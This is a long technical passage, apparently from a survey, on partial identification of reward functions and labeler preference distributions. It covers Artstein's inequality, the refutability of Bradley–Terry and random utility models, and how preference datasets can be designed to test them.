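In inverse reinforcement learning the identified set goes by the name of the feasible reward set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as the set of all objectives that the demonstrator may be optimising. For a demonstrator who never makes a mistake, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an explicit formula, following Metelli and colleagues. In a task without a fixed end, its counterpart is

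$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big]-L(s,a),$$

where $V$ is any function of the state, and $L(s,a)$ is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for all others. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping. The term $L$ is the loss from an action that the demonstrator avoids, and the data say nothing about its size.

All these conditions are linear, so linear programming can describe the set, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026). That paper also requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which removes the arbitrary scale. The set still always contains the reward function that assigns the same reward to every action in every state, because any behaviour is optimal under it.

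The set cannot be empty for the noisy model either. Take any behaviour $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, choose any function $V$, and define

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

This reward function reproduces $\pi$ exactly. When $V=0$, the reward is the logarithm of the action's probability, which is the representative that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses. So if rewards are unrestricted, demonstrations in one environment cannot refute the assumption that a reward function produced them, however erratically the person acted.

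Researchers who want a single reward function have to add an assumption. Economists often set the reward of one action in each state in advance, such as replacing the engine in John Rust's study of bus maintenance. Kang shows that this selects exactly one reward function from the set, and calls it a normalisation because it does not limit the behaviour the model can fit. It is harmless only while the environment stays the same. For the support worker, setting the question's reward to 0 selects the first reward function and setting it to 9 selects the second, and the two give opposite predictions for the new channel.

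Some methods assume instead that the reward depends only on the state, which Kang calls a real restriction. Under this assumption, the right-hand side of the last formula must be the same for every action in a state. With several actions in each state, this usually gives more equations than there are values of $V$ to choose, so most behaviour fits no such reward.

Combining different kinds of feedback can also make the set refutable. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, translate each piece of feedback into the set of reward functions that satisfy it and take the intersection. They do this to shrink the set before choosing the option with the best worst case, but the intersection can also be empty. If the worker asks the question first but strictly prefers the transcript with the immediate answer when shown both, no reward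 function satisfies both pieces of feedback. Either the worker did not act on the reward that guided the comparison, or one of the choices was a mistake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think it is unrealistic to expect any model of human behaviour to be free of such errors.

### Distributions over rankings

In the random utility model, the unknown is a distribution over rankings. Manski (2007), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, uses observed choice shares to learn about this distribution, then predicts choices in unobserved situations. In one application, the only assumption about preferences is that they are strict, meaning that nobody is indifferent between two options. Molinari explains that the method also assumes people's rankings are unrelated to the set of options they face.

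Take the shares from the earlier comparison of choice models, where A beats B in 70% of choices, B beats C in 70% and A beats C in 60%. Three responses have six possible rankings. Write $\nu_{ABC}$ for the share of the population that ranks A first, B second and C third, and similarly for the others. A population fits if

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nu_{ABC}+\nu_{ACB}+\nu_{CAB}&=0.7 &&\text{(A over B)}\\
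\nu_{ABC}+\nu_{BAC}+\nu_{BCA}&=0.7 &&\text{(B over C)}\\
\nu_{ABC}+\nu_{ACB}+\nu_{BAC}&=0.6 &&\text{(A over C)}
\end{aligned}
$$

and the six shares are non-negative and sum to one. That makes four equations for six unknowns, so many populations fit. They form a triangle with the following three populations at its corners, and every other solution is a weighted average of these.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
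|---|---|---|---|
| Rank ABC | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Rank ACB | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Rank BAC | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Rank BCA | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Rank CAB | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Rank CBA | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Would choose A from all three | 60% | 60% | 40% |

The share that ranks A above B above C therefore lies between 40% and 60%. So does the share that would choose A from all three responses, although no labeler has faced that choice. A linear program finds such limits by maximising or minimising a weighted sum, here $\nu_{ABC}+\nu_{ACB}$, subject to linear equations and inequalities.

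In this case the limits on the three-way choice are easy to check by hand. Only 60% prefer A to C, so at most 60% can choose A from all three. Only 30% prefer B to A, so at most 30% can choose B. Only 30% prefer C to B, so at most 30% can choose C, which leaves at least 40% for A. A researcher who used only the two comparisons that involve A would get a lower limit of 30% for A, since 70% and 60% of a population must overlap in at least 30% of it. The resulting interval, from 30% to 60%, is an outer set. Adding the comparison between B and C narrows it to between 40% and 60%, even though that comparison doesn't involve A.

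Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, extend the method to consumer demand, where the options are bundles of goods. They credit Manski with the result for finite sets of options, including when all the data are pairwise choices. The general condition is $p=M\nu$, where $p$ lists the observed shares and $M$ is a table of zeros and ones with a column for each ranking. They prove that the resulting limits are sharp and that every value between them is possible. They also warn that limits on separate predictions can be too wide when taken together. In the example, the share that would choose B from all three can be as low as 10%, but only if A's share is 60%.

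Stronger assumptions about the noise would give one number instead of a range. For example, Bradley–Terry fits the earlier shares of 60%, 70% and 77.8%. If the Gumbel errors behind that model also govern choices among three responses, 51.2% will choose A. Without that assumption, random utility implies only that between 37.8% and 60% will.

The prediction also provides a test of the model. Suppose the researcher offers all three responses to a population with the 70%, 70% and 60% shares. If 45% choose A, the model still fits and the set shrinks, with the share ranking ABC now between 40% and 45%. If 70% choose A, the set is empty, because at least 10% of the population would have to choose A from all three while preferring C to A, which no ranking allows.

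A share of 70% would refute the random utility model, but labelers could still have rankings. The people who saw three responses may have differed from those who saw two, or labelers may not have considered every response. Molinari describes a model by Cattaneo and colleagues in which everyone has the same ranking but considers varying subsets of the options. A model of that kind can fit all four shares.

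### Empty sets of reward functions and of distributions

No single reward function with a common link function fits the shares 70%, 70% and 60%, but many populations of individually consistent labelers do, and the set of these populations forms a triangle. An empty set of reward functions may therefore mean only that the labelers disagree with each other.

Training a reward model would not reveal the problem. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C rewards of about 0.42, 0 and −0.42. It predicts shares of 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C. This makes A against C the most lopsided comparison, although it is the closest in the data.

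Whether any single reward function fits also depends on how much noise the model allows. If only the direction of each majority counts, any reward function with $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)$ fits the same three shares. If no distribution over reward functions fits, that is much stronger evidence against consistent labelers, because disagreement among them cannot produce this result when the same mix of people labeled every pair. Even then, a single ordering may fit the majorities, as it does with the earlier shares of 90%, 90% and 60%.

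A distribution over rankings also leaves out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Infinitely many reward functions produce each ranking, so the identified set of distributions over reward functions is much larger than the triangle. Even though 70% of people prefer A to B, the average reward of A could be higher or lower than that of B.

### How the computation grows

Testing whether a single reward function fits the choices is fast. For Bradley–Terry, the researcher adds up log-odds and checks whether they are consistent. To test majorities alone, a computer looks for a cycle, and for one unknown link function it solves a linear program with one unknown per response. The random utility model is far harder to test because its linear program has one unknown per ranking, and $n$ responses have $n!$ rankings. Five responses have 120 rankings, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have about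 $2.4\times10^{18}$, which is too many to list even though twenty responses form only 190 pairs.

Larger problems are manageable because, in a linear program like this one, if any distribution fits the shares, then so does one that uses no more rankings than there are equations. With ten responses and a share for each of the 45 pairs, 46 rankings are enough. Column generation, a method for which Kitamura and Stoye point to work by Smeulders, looks for them without listing every ranking. It begins with a small collection of rankings, finds the best fit they allow, and then searches for another ranking that would improve the fit, stopping when none exists. Each search is itself a hard ranking problem, so the method can still be slow in the worst case. Molinari reports that Kitamura and Stoye's own test for consumer demand also looked prohibitively large until they developed methods that made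 it tractable.

Stronger assumptions about preferences can also reduce the number of possible rankings. Manski's second application assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's attributes, with weights that can differ in any way between people. If ten responses differ in only two attributes, such as accuracy and brevity, this assumption allows at most 90 of their 3,628,800 rankings (leaving ties aside). It also makes the model easier to refute. Suppose B lies exactly halfway between A and C in both accuracy and brevity. Nobody whose utility is a weighted sum can rank B first or last, so only ABC and CBA remain, and A must beat B exactly as often as B beats C and as A beats C. The assumption therefore rules out shares of 70%, 70% and 60%, which many populations could produce without it.

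## Using random sets when a model allows several choices

In the random utility model, a labeler's ranking determines what they pick from any menu of responses. Real labelers are often less predictable. Some are indifferent between two responses, perhaps because they differ only by a comma. Others have incomplete preferences, so they cannot rank some pairs at all. A labeler might find one legal answer more thorough and another clearer, without knowing which matters more. If a developer fixes a typo in the clearer answer, an indifferent labeler will now choose it, but a labeler who cannot weigh clarity against thoroughness may still be unable to choose. Labelers may also fail to consider every response. Someone who sees four long answers may read two of them and pick the better one.

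In all these cases the researcher can work out which choices a labeler might make, but not which one the labeler will make. The researcher could add a rule, such as a coin toss between responses the labeler can't rank, or a fixed probability of reading each response. But a false rule can make a good model fail or a bad one look precise. Random set theory lets the researcher do without such a rule. The theory grew out of work by Choquet, Aumann and Debreu in the 1950s and 1960s, and Molinari says it entered econometrics with a paper she wrote with Arie Beresteanu in 2008.

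### Artstein's inequality

Let $G$ be the set of responses that the model allows a labeler to choose. It depends on which labeler the researcher happens to draw, so it is a random set, a set that varies by chance. The labeler's actual choice $Y$ is a selection from $G$, which means that it always lies in $G$. Two functions describe how $G$ varies across labelers. For any group $K$ of responses,

$$C(K)=P(G\subseteq K),\qquad T(K)=P(G\cap K\neq\varnothing).$$

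The containment functional $C$ gives the share of labelers whose allowed choices all lie in $K$, so they must choose from $K$. The capacity functional $T$ gives the share with at least one allowed choice in $K$, so they could choose from $K$.

Artstein's inequality, which Zvi Artstein published in 1983, is

$$P(Y\in K)\;\ge\;P(G\subseteq K)\qquad\text{for every group } K.$$

In words, the share of choices in $K$ must be at least the share of labelers whose allowed choices are all in $K$. Applying the inequality to the responses outside $K$ gives an equivalent upper limit, $P(Y\in K)\le P(G\cap K\neq\varnothing)$.

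Any true model satisfies these inequalities. Artstein proved the converse: if the shares satisfy the inequality for every $K$, there is some way for labelers to choose from their allowed sets that produces exactly those shares. With finitely many responses, this follows from a counting argument. Suppose we try to assign each labeler to one of their allowed responses so that every response gets its observed share. This can fail only if some group of responses has a combined share smaller than the share of labelers whose allowed responses are all in that group, which the inequalities rule out. A researcher who checks every $K$ has therefore used everything that the model and the choices imply, so the resulting identified set is sharp.

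Suppose A receives 50% of the choices, B 30% and C 20%, and a researcher wants to know whether the following population could have produced these shares. 40% of labelers can choose only A, 20% can choose only B, 30% can choose A or B, and 10% can choose B or C. Each response receives at least the share of labelers who can choose only that response. But 90% of labelers can choose only from A and B, so those two responses must together receive at least 90% of the choices. They received 80%, so the researcher can rule this population out. The forced-choice interval of 30% to 60% in the first section follows from the same inequality, if the labelers without a preference are those who could choose either response.

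### Core-determining classes

With three responses, there are six groups to check, excluding the empty group and the group of all three, for which the inequality always holds. With ten responses there are 1,022, and with twenty there are more than a million. Many of these checks are redundant. In the population above, no labeler has exactly A and C as possible choices, so the inequality for the group of A and C is the sum of the inequalities for A and for C. Galichon and Henry coined the term core-determining class for a collection of groups whose inequalities imply all the others.

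Luo, Ponomarev and Wang (2025) work out the smallest such class in *Selecting Inequalities for Sharp Identification in Models with Set-Valued Predictions*. The check for $K$ is redundant if $K$ splits into two parts and every allowed set inside $K$ lies wholly in one of them. It is also redundant if the responses outside $K$ split into two parts and no allowed set includes responses from both. They prove that these are the only non-trivial redundancies and give an algorithm that builds the smallest class without examining every group.

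How many checks this avoids depends on how the allowed sets overlap. Several of the economic examples have 16 possible outcomes and therefore 65,534 groups. Checking 22 groups is enough for a single firm that decides each year whether to operate in a market, and checking 94 is enough for four competing firms deciding whether to enter one. If the four firms benefit from one another's presence, the allowed sets overlap so heavily that the smallest class still has 23,770 groups. The class depends only on which allowed sets can occur, not on how common each one is, so a researcher can often compute it once and use it for every candidate population.

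Checking even a large number of inequalities may be manageable. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019) simulated a problem with 17 options and 324,513 inequalities. On one workstation, testing a candidate took less than two seconds and mapping the whole set took less than 20 hours.

### Labelers who overlook a response

Barseghyan and colleagues study a model in which each person considers at least some minimum number of the available options and chooses the best of those. The model doesn't specify which options people consider, and it lets their attention depend on their preferences in any way. If the minimum is one, every choice fits every ranking, so we can learn nothing about preferences from the choices.

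Suppose that each labeler sees three responses and considers at least two. A labeler who overlooks their favourite picks their second choice, but nobody picks the response they rank last, because they have always considered something better. The allowed set is therefore the labeler's top two. Write $\ell_A$, $\ell_B$ and $\ell_C$ for the shares of labelers who rank A, B and C last. Labelers who rank A last can choose only B or C, so Artstein's inequality for the group of B and C requires $P(Y\in\{B,C\})\ge \ell_A$. With choice shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the three pairs of responses give

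$$\ell_A\le 50\%,\qquad \ell_B\le 70\%,\qquad \ell_C\le 80\%.$$

Every labeler has two allowed choices, so the checks for single responses add no further restrictions. The sharp set consists of all nonnegative shares $\ell_A$, $\ell_B$ and $\ell_C$ that satisfy these caps and sum to 100%.

We can learn something from the choices about which response labelers like least, but almost nothing about which they like best. Everyone might rank A first. Half might rank the responses ABC and half ACB, and the 30% who chose B and the 20% who chose C might have overlooked A. It is also possible that nobody ranks A first, since the 50% who chose A might all rank the responses BAC and have overlooked B.

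Choices from a single menu can never refute this model. The three caps always sum to 200%, so setting each $\ell$ to half its cap, here 25%, 35% and 40%, gives a population that fits. Informally, everyone might have considered all three responses and picked their favourite.

Choices from further menus can refute the model. Suppose the same population also compares A with B and A with C. Labelers consider both responses when there are only two, so these choices reveal their true preferences. If 80% choose B over A and 80% choose C over A, at least 60% must prefer both B and C to A, and so rank A last. But half the population chose A from the menu of three, so at most 50% can rank it last, and the identified set is empty. Both pairs are necessary because, under this model, any three-way shares are compatible with any share for a single pair.

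Allowing for overlooked responses makes the model harder to refute. In the earlier population with pairwise shares of 70%, 70% and 60%, random utility was refuted when 70% chose A from all three responses. That result no longer refutes it if labelers may overlook one response, because some who prefer C to A may have missed C.

Barseghyan and colleagues show how to relax the assumption that every labeler considers at least two responses. If each labeler has at most a 20% chance of considering only one response, then labelers who rank A last may choose it up to 20% of the time. The cap on the share of labelers who rank A last rises from 50% to 62.5%, since $0.375+0.2\times0.625=0.5$.

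They apply the method to 111,890 American households that bought car insurance with a deductible (the part of a claim that the customer pays) of \$100, \$200, \$250, \$500 or \$1,000. Raising the deductible from \$100 to \$200 reduced the premium by the same amount as raising it from \$200 to \$250. The second step saves the same money for half the added risk, so a household that gains from the first step should almost always take the second too. But 15.2% chose \$200, more than chose \$100 and \$250 combined. They estimate that at least 76% of households considered only some of the five deductibles. They assume that households maximise expected utility, so a household that considered all five and miscalculated would also count towards the 76%.

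In the same data, an added assumption about attention can greatly narrow the estimated range of risk premiums. Without one, the estimates imply that a household with average risk aversion would pay between \$62 and \$307 more than the expected loss to avoid a 10% chance of losing \$1,000. Assuming that households consider a random selection of deductibles, unrelated to their preferences, shrinks the range to between \$115 and \$117. However, the data reject the model that produces this narrower range.

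### Labelers who cannot rank two responses

*Identification of Incomplete Preferences* (Beresteanu and Rigotti, 2021) gives each option a lower and an upper utility instead of a single number. A person prefers one option to another only if its lower utility exceeds the other's upper utility. If the two ranges overlap, the person can't rank the options. The person may choose any option as long as they don't prefer another available option to it. Suppose a labeler's utility ranges are 6 to 8 for response A, 5 to 7 for B and 2 to 5.5 for C. The labeler can't rank A against B, or B against C, but prefers A to C. When all three are available, the set of allowed choices is therefore A and B.

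The unknowns are now the shares of labelers with each possible allowed set. Write $\theta_A$ for the share who could choose only A, $\theta_{AB}$ for the share who could choose either A or B but not C, and so on. With choice shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, Artstein's inequality gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\theta_A&\le 50\%, & \theta_A+\theta_B+\theta_{AB}&\le 80\%,\\
\theta_B&\le 30\%, & \theta_A+\theta_C+\theta_{AC}&\le 70\%,\\
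\theta_C&\le 20\%, & \theta_B+\theta_C+\theta_{BC}&\le 50\%.
\end{aligned}
$$

These conditions, and the requirement that the seven shares are non-negative and sum to 100%, describe the sharp set. The example with overlooked responses is the special case in which every allowed set has exactly two members. Using only the left-hand column would give an outer set, which includes a population where 90% could choose A or B and 10% could choose only C. The right-hand column rules that population out, because 20% of choices went to C.

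The sharp set always includes a population in which everybody can rank all the responses, and another in which nobody can rank any of them. One set of shares therefore cannot refute complete preferences. Beresteanu and Rigotti show that an instrumental variable can. In their setting, this is something that affects choices without affecting preferences, such as the order in which two responses appear on the screen. People who prefer A choose it in either order, so their share can be no larger than A's lowest choice share. The same goes for B. Suppose 65% choose A when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. Then at most 55% prefer A and at most 35% prefer B, so at least 10% cannot rank them. In general,

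$$\theta_{AB}\;\ge\;\max_z P(Y=A\mid z)-\min_z P(Y=A\mid z),$$

where $z$ is the value of the instrument. The data can show whether order affects choices, but the researcher has to assume that it doesn't affect preferences. If preferences do shift a little with the order, the argument still works as long as choices shift by more.

They apply the formula to the 2018 elections to the Supreme Court of Ohio, where the ballot did not list parties and the order of names varied between precincts. In Lorain County, Donnelly's predicted share against Baldwin was 67.5% in precincts that listed Donnelly first and 64.9% elsewhere. The corresponding shares for Stewart against DeGenaro were 58.0% and 54.7%. By the formula, at least 2.6% of those who voted in the first race and 3.3% in the second could not rank the candidates. About a quarter of the people who went to the polls left each race blank. If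 all of them abstained because they couldn't rank the candidates, the minimum rises to about 27% of everyone who went to the polls in the first race and 29% in the second.

The smaller figures are fragile because Beresteanu and Rigotti treat their estimates as exact population shares, without allowing for sampling error, and report that the effect of ballot order differed between counties and was negative in some. A voter who preferred the second candidate but read only the first name would also produce the same effect as one with incomplete preferences. An order effect among labelers is evidence that some of them do not choose by comparing the two responses and picking the one they prefer, but we would need other evidence to tell whether they are undecided or careless.

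Incomplete preferences also change what a developer can infer from an experiment. If every labeler can rank the responses and chooses accordingly, improving A cannot reduce its share. Suppose instead that 30% of labelers prefer A, 30% prefer B, and the other 40% can't rank them but all happen to choose A, which gives A 70%. The developer then improves A, and now 35% prefer A and 25% prefer B. If the undecided 40% now split evenly, A's share falls to 55%, although every labeler values A more than before.

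### Non-empty outer sets from a false model

The number of inequalities can be very large, so researchers often check only those that seem important and report the resulting outer set. This is merely cautious if the model is true, but *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (Kédagni, Li and Mourifié, 2021) shows that the outer set can be badly misleading if the model is false.

In the model with overlooked responses, for example, the menu of three implied that at most 50% of labelers rank A last, and the two pairs implied that at least 60% do. A researcher who used only the first result would find a non-empty set and no evidence against the model. So would one who used only the second, but the two would disagree about whether most labelers like A least. Kédagni and colleagues call such partial versions of a model discordant. They prove that, for models built on Artstein's inequality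 with finitely many possible choices, and under fairly mild conditions, the full model is refuted exactly when two collections of inequalities each leave a non-empty set but the two sets have no value in common. If the model is refuted, any non-empty outer set a researcher reports can be narrowed, by adding inequalities, to a non-empty set that some other selection of inequalities contradicts.

A narrow outer set is no more reassuring. In the first section, the intervals for two teams of labelers, 30% to 60% and 65% to 95%, did not overlap, which refuted the assumption that both teams had the same true share and at most 30% undecided. But a researcher who pools the two teams in equal numbers gets an interval from 47.5% to 77.5%, which does not reveal the conflict. Giving the second team 13 times the weight of the first produces an interval from 62.5% to 92.5%, and reversing the weights produces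 one from 32.5% to 62.5%. Someone who imposed both of these restrictions would conclude that exactly 62.5% of labelers prefer A, a figure outside both teams' intervals. Kédagni and colleagues prove that the right weights can single out any value in the gap between the two teams' intervals, and that the gap widens as the assumption becomes more false. Luo and colleagues also warn that a very narrow outer set may be a sign that the model is false.

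A non-empty set shows that the model fits the population shares only if the researcher has checked a core-determining class for every menu or used a computation that covers all the inequalities at once. There is no risk of conflicting answers if the assumptions are nested, meaning that each one implies the next. Bradley–Terry, the model with one unknown increasing link function, and the model that uses only the majorities are nested in this order. If Bradley–Terry fails and the other two fit, those two may differ in how tightly they restrict the rewards, but they cannot contradict each other.

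## Collecting comparisons that can show a model is wrong

Checking every restriction can't show that a model is wrong if the data impose no restrictions. In most human feedback data, labelers compare only two responses to each prompt, so some reward function fits whatever they choose. Researchers who want a test that the model can fail have to plan for it when they collect the comparisons.

### Counting the restrictions

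Suppose labelers compare $m$ pairs among $n$ responses to one prompt, and the pairs link all the responses, directly or through others. Bradley–Terry gives each response its own reward, but only differences matter, so there are $n-1$ unknowns. The choice shares therefore leave

$$m-(n-1)$$

restrictions to test. It takes $n-1$ pairs to link the responses, and their shares fix the rewards. Every further pair closes a loop, so its share has to match the one that those rewards predict.

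Comparing a single pair of responses puts no testable restriction on the model. Comparing all three pairs among three responses gives one restriction, and comparing all six pairs among four responses gives three. For example, if people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 70% and A over D 80%, the model requires them to choose B over C 60.9% of the time, B over D 72.7% and C over D 63.2%. If the researcher compares four responses only in a chain (A with B, B with C, C with D), the data cannot test the model, however many labels the researcher collects.

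Comparisons that form no loop can't show that a looser model is wrong either. Suppose preferences on different pairs are independent across a population of labelers. If the pairs form no loop, each labeler's preferences can't contradict each other, so every labeler still has a ranking, and random utility can produce any shares. With a loop, the looser models limit the last share to a range instead of a single number.

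Reward-model training data usually contain no loops. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons. The paper contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models and each result is treated as a comparison of the models themselves. There, 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. If every model were compared with every other, there would be 8,385 pairs and 8,256 restrictions, but these would test scores for whole models, not rewards for responses.

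With a fixed number of pairs, testing more restrictions means covering fewer prompts. A developer who collects 12 pairs can use one on each of 12 prompts, but this tests no restrictions. The same number of pairs can form a triangle on each of four prompts, which gives four restrictions, or cover all six pairs among four responses on each of two prompts, which gives six. More prompts are usually better for training, which is presumably why so few developers collect loops.

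### Reward models that share parameters

A trained reward model computes rewards from features of the prompt and response. It uses the same parameters for every prompt and response, so the rewards can't vary independently, and comparisons on one prompt restrict what the model can predict on another. Sun and colleagues trace this use of features to Springall, who in 1973 made Bradley–Terry scores a weighted sum of known features.

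Suppose the reward is $\theta$ times an accuracy score. On one prompt, A is one point more accurate than B and 60% of people choose A, so $\theta$ is 0.41. On another prompt, D is two points more accurate than E, so the model predicts that 69.2% will choose D. If 80% choose D, the model is wrong, even though there is only one pair per prompt. If the reward has $k$ weights and the comparisons can identify all of them, $m$ pairs leave $m-k$ restrictions to test.

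However, this test covers the features and Bradley–Terry together, so the failure does not show which is wrong. If the second prompt was medical, labelers may care more about accuracy there, and a second weight for medical accuracy would make both shares fit. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, defend the assumption of linear utility in the same way, since one can enrich the features if utility is not linear in the original attributes. A triangle on a single prompt tests the choice model regardless of how the rewards depend on features.

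Sun and colleagues also argue for asking labelers to compare responses to different prompts. They propose this to improve training, but these comparisons can also close loops. If labelers compare A with B for one prompt and D with E for another, adding A against D and B against E gives four pairs among four responses, which yields one restriction. However, a preference between responses to different prompts, such as a recipe and an answer about tax, is harder to interpret.

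### Rankings, ratings and picking the best of four

Asking one labeler to rank four responses is an inexpensive way to get six pairwise comparisons, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. A labeler who would choose A over B, B over C and C over A in separate comparisons must still put the three in order, so the data will show three consistent preferences. Ratings also rule out cycles, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C.

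If every labeler ranks all the responses, a random utility model always fits, because the pooled shares come from a mixture of rankings. Bradley–Terry can still fail, as it does for the earlier population of consistent labelers with shares of 70%, 70% and 60%. Rankings also reveal more than separate pairs about which preferences go together in one person, so a researcher may want rankings for estimation and pairs for testing.

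Collecting both choices and numerical ratings can reveal inconsistencies that neither format would show alone. In an experiment that Ghafouri and colleagues recount, Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people may choose A over B and yet give B the higher number on a scale.

When labelers pick a single favourite from four responses, developers often turn each choice into three pairs, with the favourite beating each of the others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, expands 3,144 choices into 9,432 pairs. The three pairs from one choice leave no restrictions to test. If many labelers see the same four responses, their pooled pairs appear to leave three restrictions, but the expansion guarantees that Bradley–Terry satisfies them, whatever the labelers would have done in real pairwise comparisons. Suppose, with three responses, that 50% of labelers pick A, 30%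 pick B and 20% pick C. After expansion, A beats B in $50/(50+30)=62.5\%$ of pairs, B beats C in 60% and A beats C in 71.4%, exactly as Bradley–Terry requires.

Real choices from menus of different sizes provide a test. In this example, if the Gumbel errors behind Bradley–Terry also govern larger menus, A must also beat B in 62.5% of direct comparisons. Random utility requires only that no response gains share when the menu grows, so A's share against B must lie between 50% and 70%. A menu of $k$ responses gives $k-1$ independent shares, so the number of Bradley–Terry restrictions is the sum of $k-1$ over all the menus, minus $n-1$.

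### Repeated questions and repeated labelers

A single label on a pair gives almost no information about how often people choose one option over the other, so any test of these choice shares needs many labels on the same pair. When a test compares shares across the three pairs formed from three options, assigning labelers to pairs at random guards against a mismatch that only reflects differences between the people who labeled each pair.

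Asking the same labeler the same question twice adds a restriction even with one pair and no loop. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, code a choice of A as $+1$ and of B as $-1$, and write $\tau$ for the variance across labelers in their average answer. They prove that

$$P(\text{two labelers disagree})-P(\text{one labeler disagrees with themselves})=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

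If 60% of choices go to A, two different labelers disagree 48% of the time. Under a single reward function with independent noise, one labeler's two answers should also differ 48% of the time. If they differ only 20% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.56 and the labelers have lasting differences. A single label from each person could not show this. The formula assumes that the two answers are independent given the labeler. Labelers who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem more consistent than they are, so it is better to ask again in a later session.

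Asking the same labelers two different questions can also show that a model is wrong. Suppose 60% choose A over B on one prompt and 70% choose D over E on another. If labels are independent, 42% of labelers should choose both A and D. If 55% do, the independence assumption fails. This test also needs no loop, only an identifier that shows which labels came from the same person.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that researchers can find a pair of responses for any difference in features. Under these assumptions, one comparison per person identifies the average weights but not their spread, while two identify the entire distribution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that anonymous labels cannot reveal even the average reward. The results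 are compatible because Ge and colleagues also assume that everyone's weights have the same overall size, which rules out differences in how strongly people care.

To observe a cycle in one person's choices among A, B and C, a researcher has to ask that person to compare all three pairs. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, note that if B has already beaten both A and C, the A–C comparison can't produce a cycle. A test of Bradley–Terry still needs that comparison, because the model predicts how often A is chosen over C from the choice shares for the other two pairs.

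### Order and ties

If a pair is shown in both orders, the same difference in reward has to explain two choice shares, which adds one restriction per pair. Rewording the responses also adds a restriction, but someone has to judge that the meaning is unchanged. An average over a whole dataset is a weaker check. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a mean preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3 and infer that position had little effect. But biases towards the first response on some pairs and the second on others would give the same average if they cancelled out.

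If labelers without a preference toss a coin when forced to choose, a 60% share for A is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 80% of labelers having no preference, by the formula of Saravanan and colleagues. At 80%, the labelers without a preference split evenly between A and B, and the other 20% all prefer A. A "no preference" button shows how many labelers have no preference, provided they use it honestly.

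The button can also make a single-reward model testable with one pair per prompt. In Davidson's extension of Bradley–Terry, which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies to language models, the tie share is a fixed multiple of the geometric mean of the other two shares:

$$P(\text{tie})=\kappa\sqrt{P(A\succ B)\,P(B\succ A)}.$$

Suppose 40% choose A, 40% choose B and 20% report a tie, so $\kappa$ is 0.5. On any other pair where one option wins four times as often as the other, ties must make up 16.7% of the answers. Two separate pairs supply four independent shares for three unknowns, which leaves one restriction. This restriction mostly tests Davidson's assumption that $\kappa$ is the same for every pair, which a researcher might reasonably doubt before seeing any data.

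### What four open datasets can test

| Dataset | What the labeler does | Labelers per prompt | Can a free reward for each response fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Rates up to four responses on a slider | One | No, because ratings form a ranking |
| Community Alignment | Picks the best of four | At least ten on 2,582 prompts | No, because each prompt has one menu |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Compares two responses | Three to five | No, because each prompt has one pair |
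| LFQA-HP-1M | Mostly votes on forum answers | Varies | Not through cycles in the forum data |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people to write their own prompts and rate the responses on a slider. The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. After the first turn, they rated two responses at a time, both from the model they had liked best. Each score is linked to the person who gave it, so researchers can compare someone's judgments across prompts. But because participants wrote their own prompts, researchers cannot calculate what share of people chose each response from a given set. The few repeated items are accidental, such as people saying hello more than once.

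The Community Alignment dataset comes closer to meeting the requirements for a test. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 labelers, each with an identifier. The median is 67 comparisons per labeler, compared with 19 in PRISM. Where ten or more people choose from the same four responses, their choices reveal disagreement, and the identifiers allow checks on independence across prompts. Adding a few direct comparisons between those responses would make Bradley–Terry testable on each prompt.

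Zhang and colleagues also address a problem that counting restrictions cannot detect. If the responses are all alike, labelers with very different values have nothing to disagree about, so a single reward function fits easily. They classified responses by whether they expressed traditional or secular values, and survival or self-expression values. In 60% to 80% of cases, four responses sampled independently from a language model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed survival values. To get more varied responses, they asked one model for four at once that "represent diverse values".

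The processing of HelpSteer3-Preference removes evidence that a specification test would need. Labelers say which response is better and by how much, with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues keep the three labels that agree most, and drop the pair if even those are far apart. Suppose five labelers give −2, −2, 2, 2 and 3, where positive numbers favour the second response. The three remaining labels are 2, 2 and 3, which all favour the second response, although 40% of the labelers preferred the first. Wang and colleagues also drop any pair that a labeler marked as having no valid response. This filtering may well produce a better training signal, but the remaining labels no longer estimate choice shares, so a specification test on them could reject a true model or fail to reject a false one.

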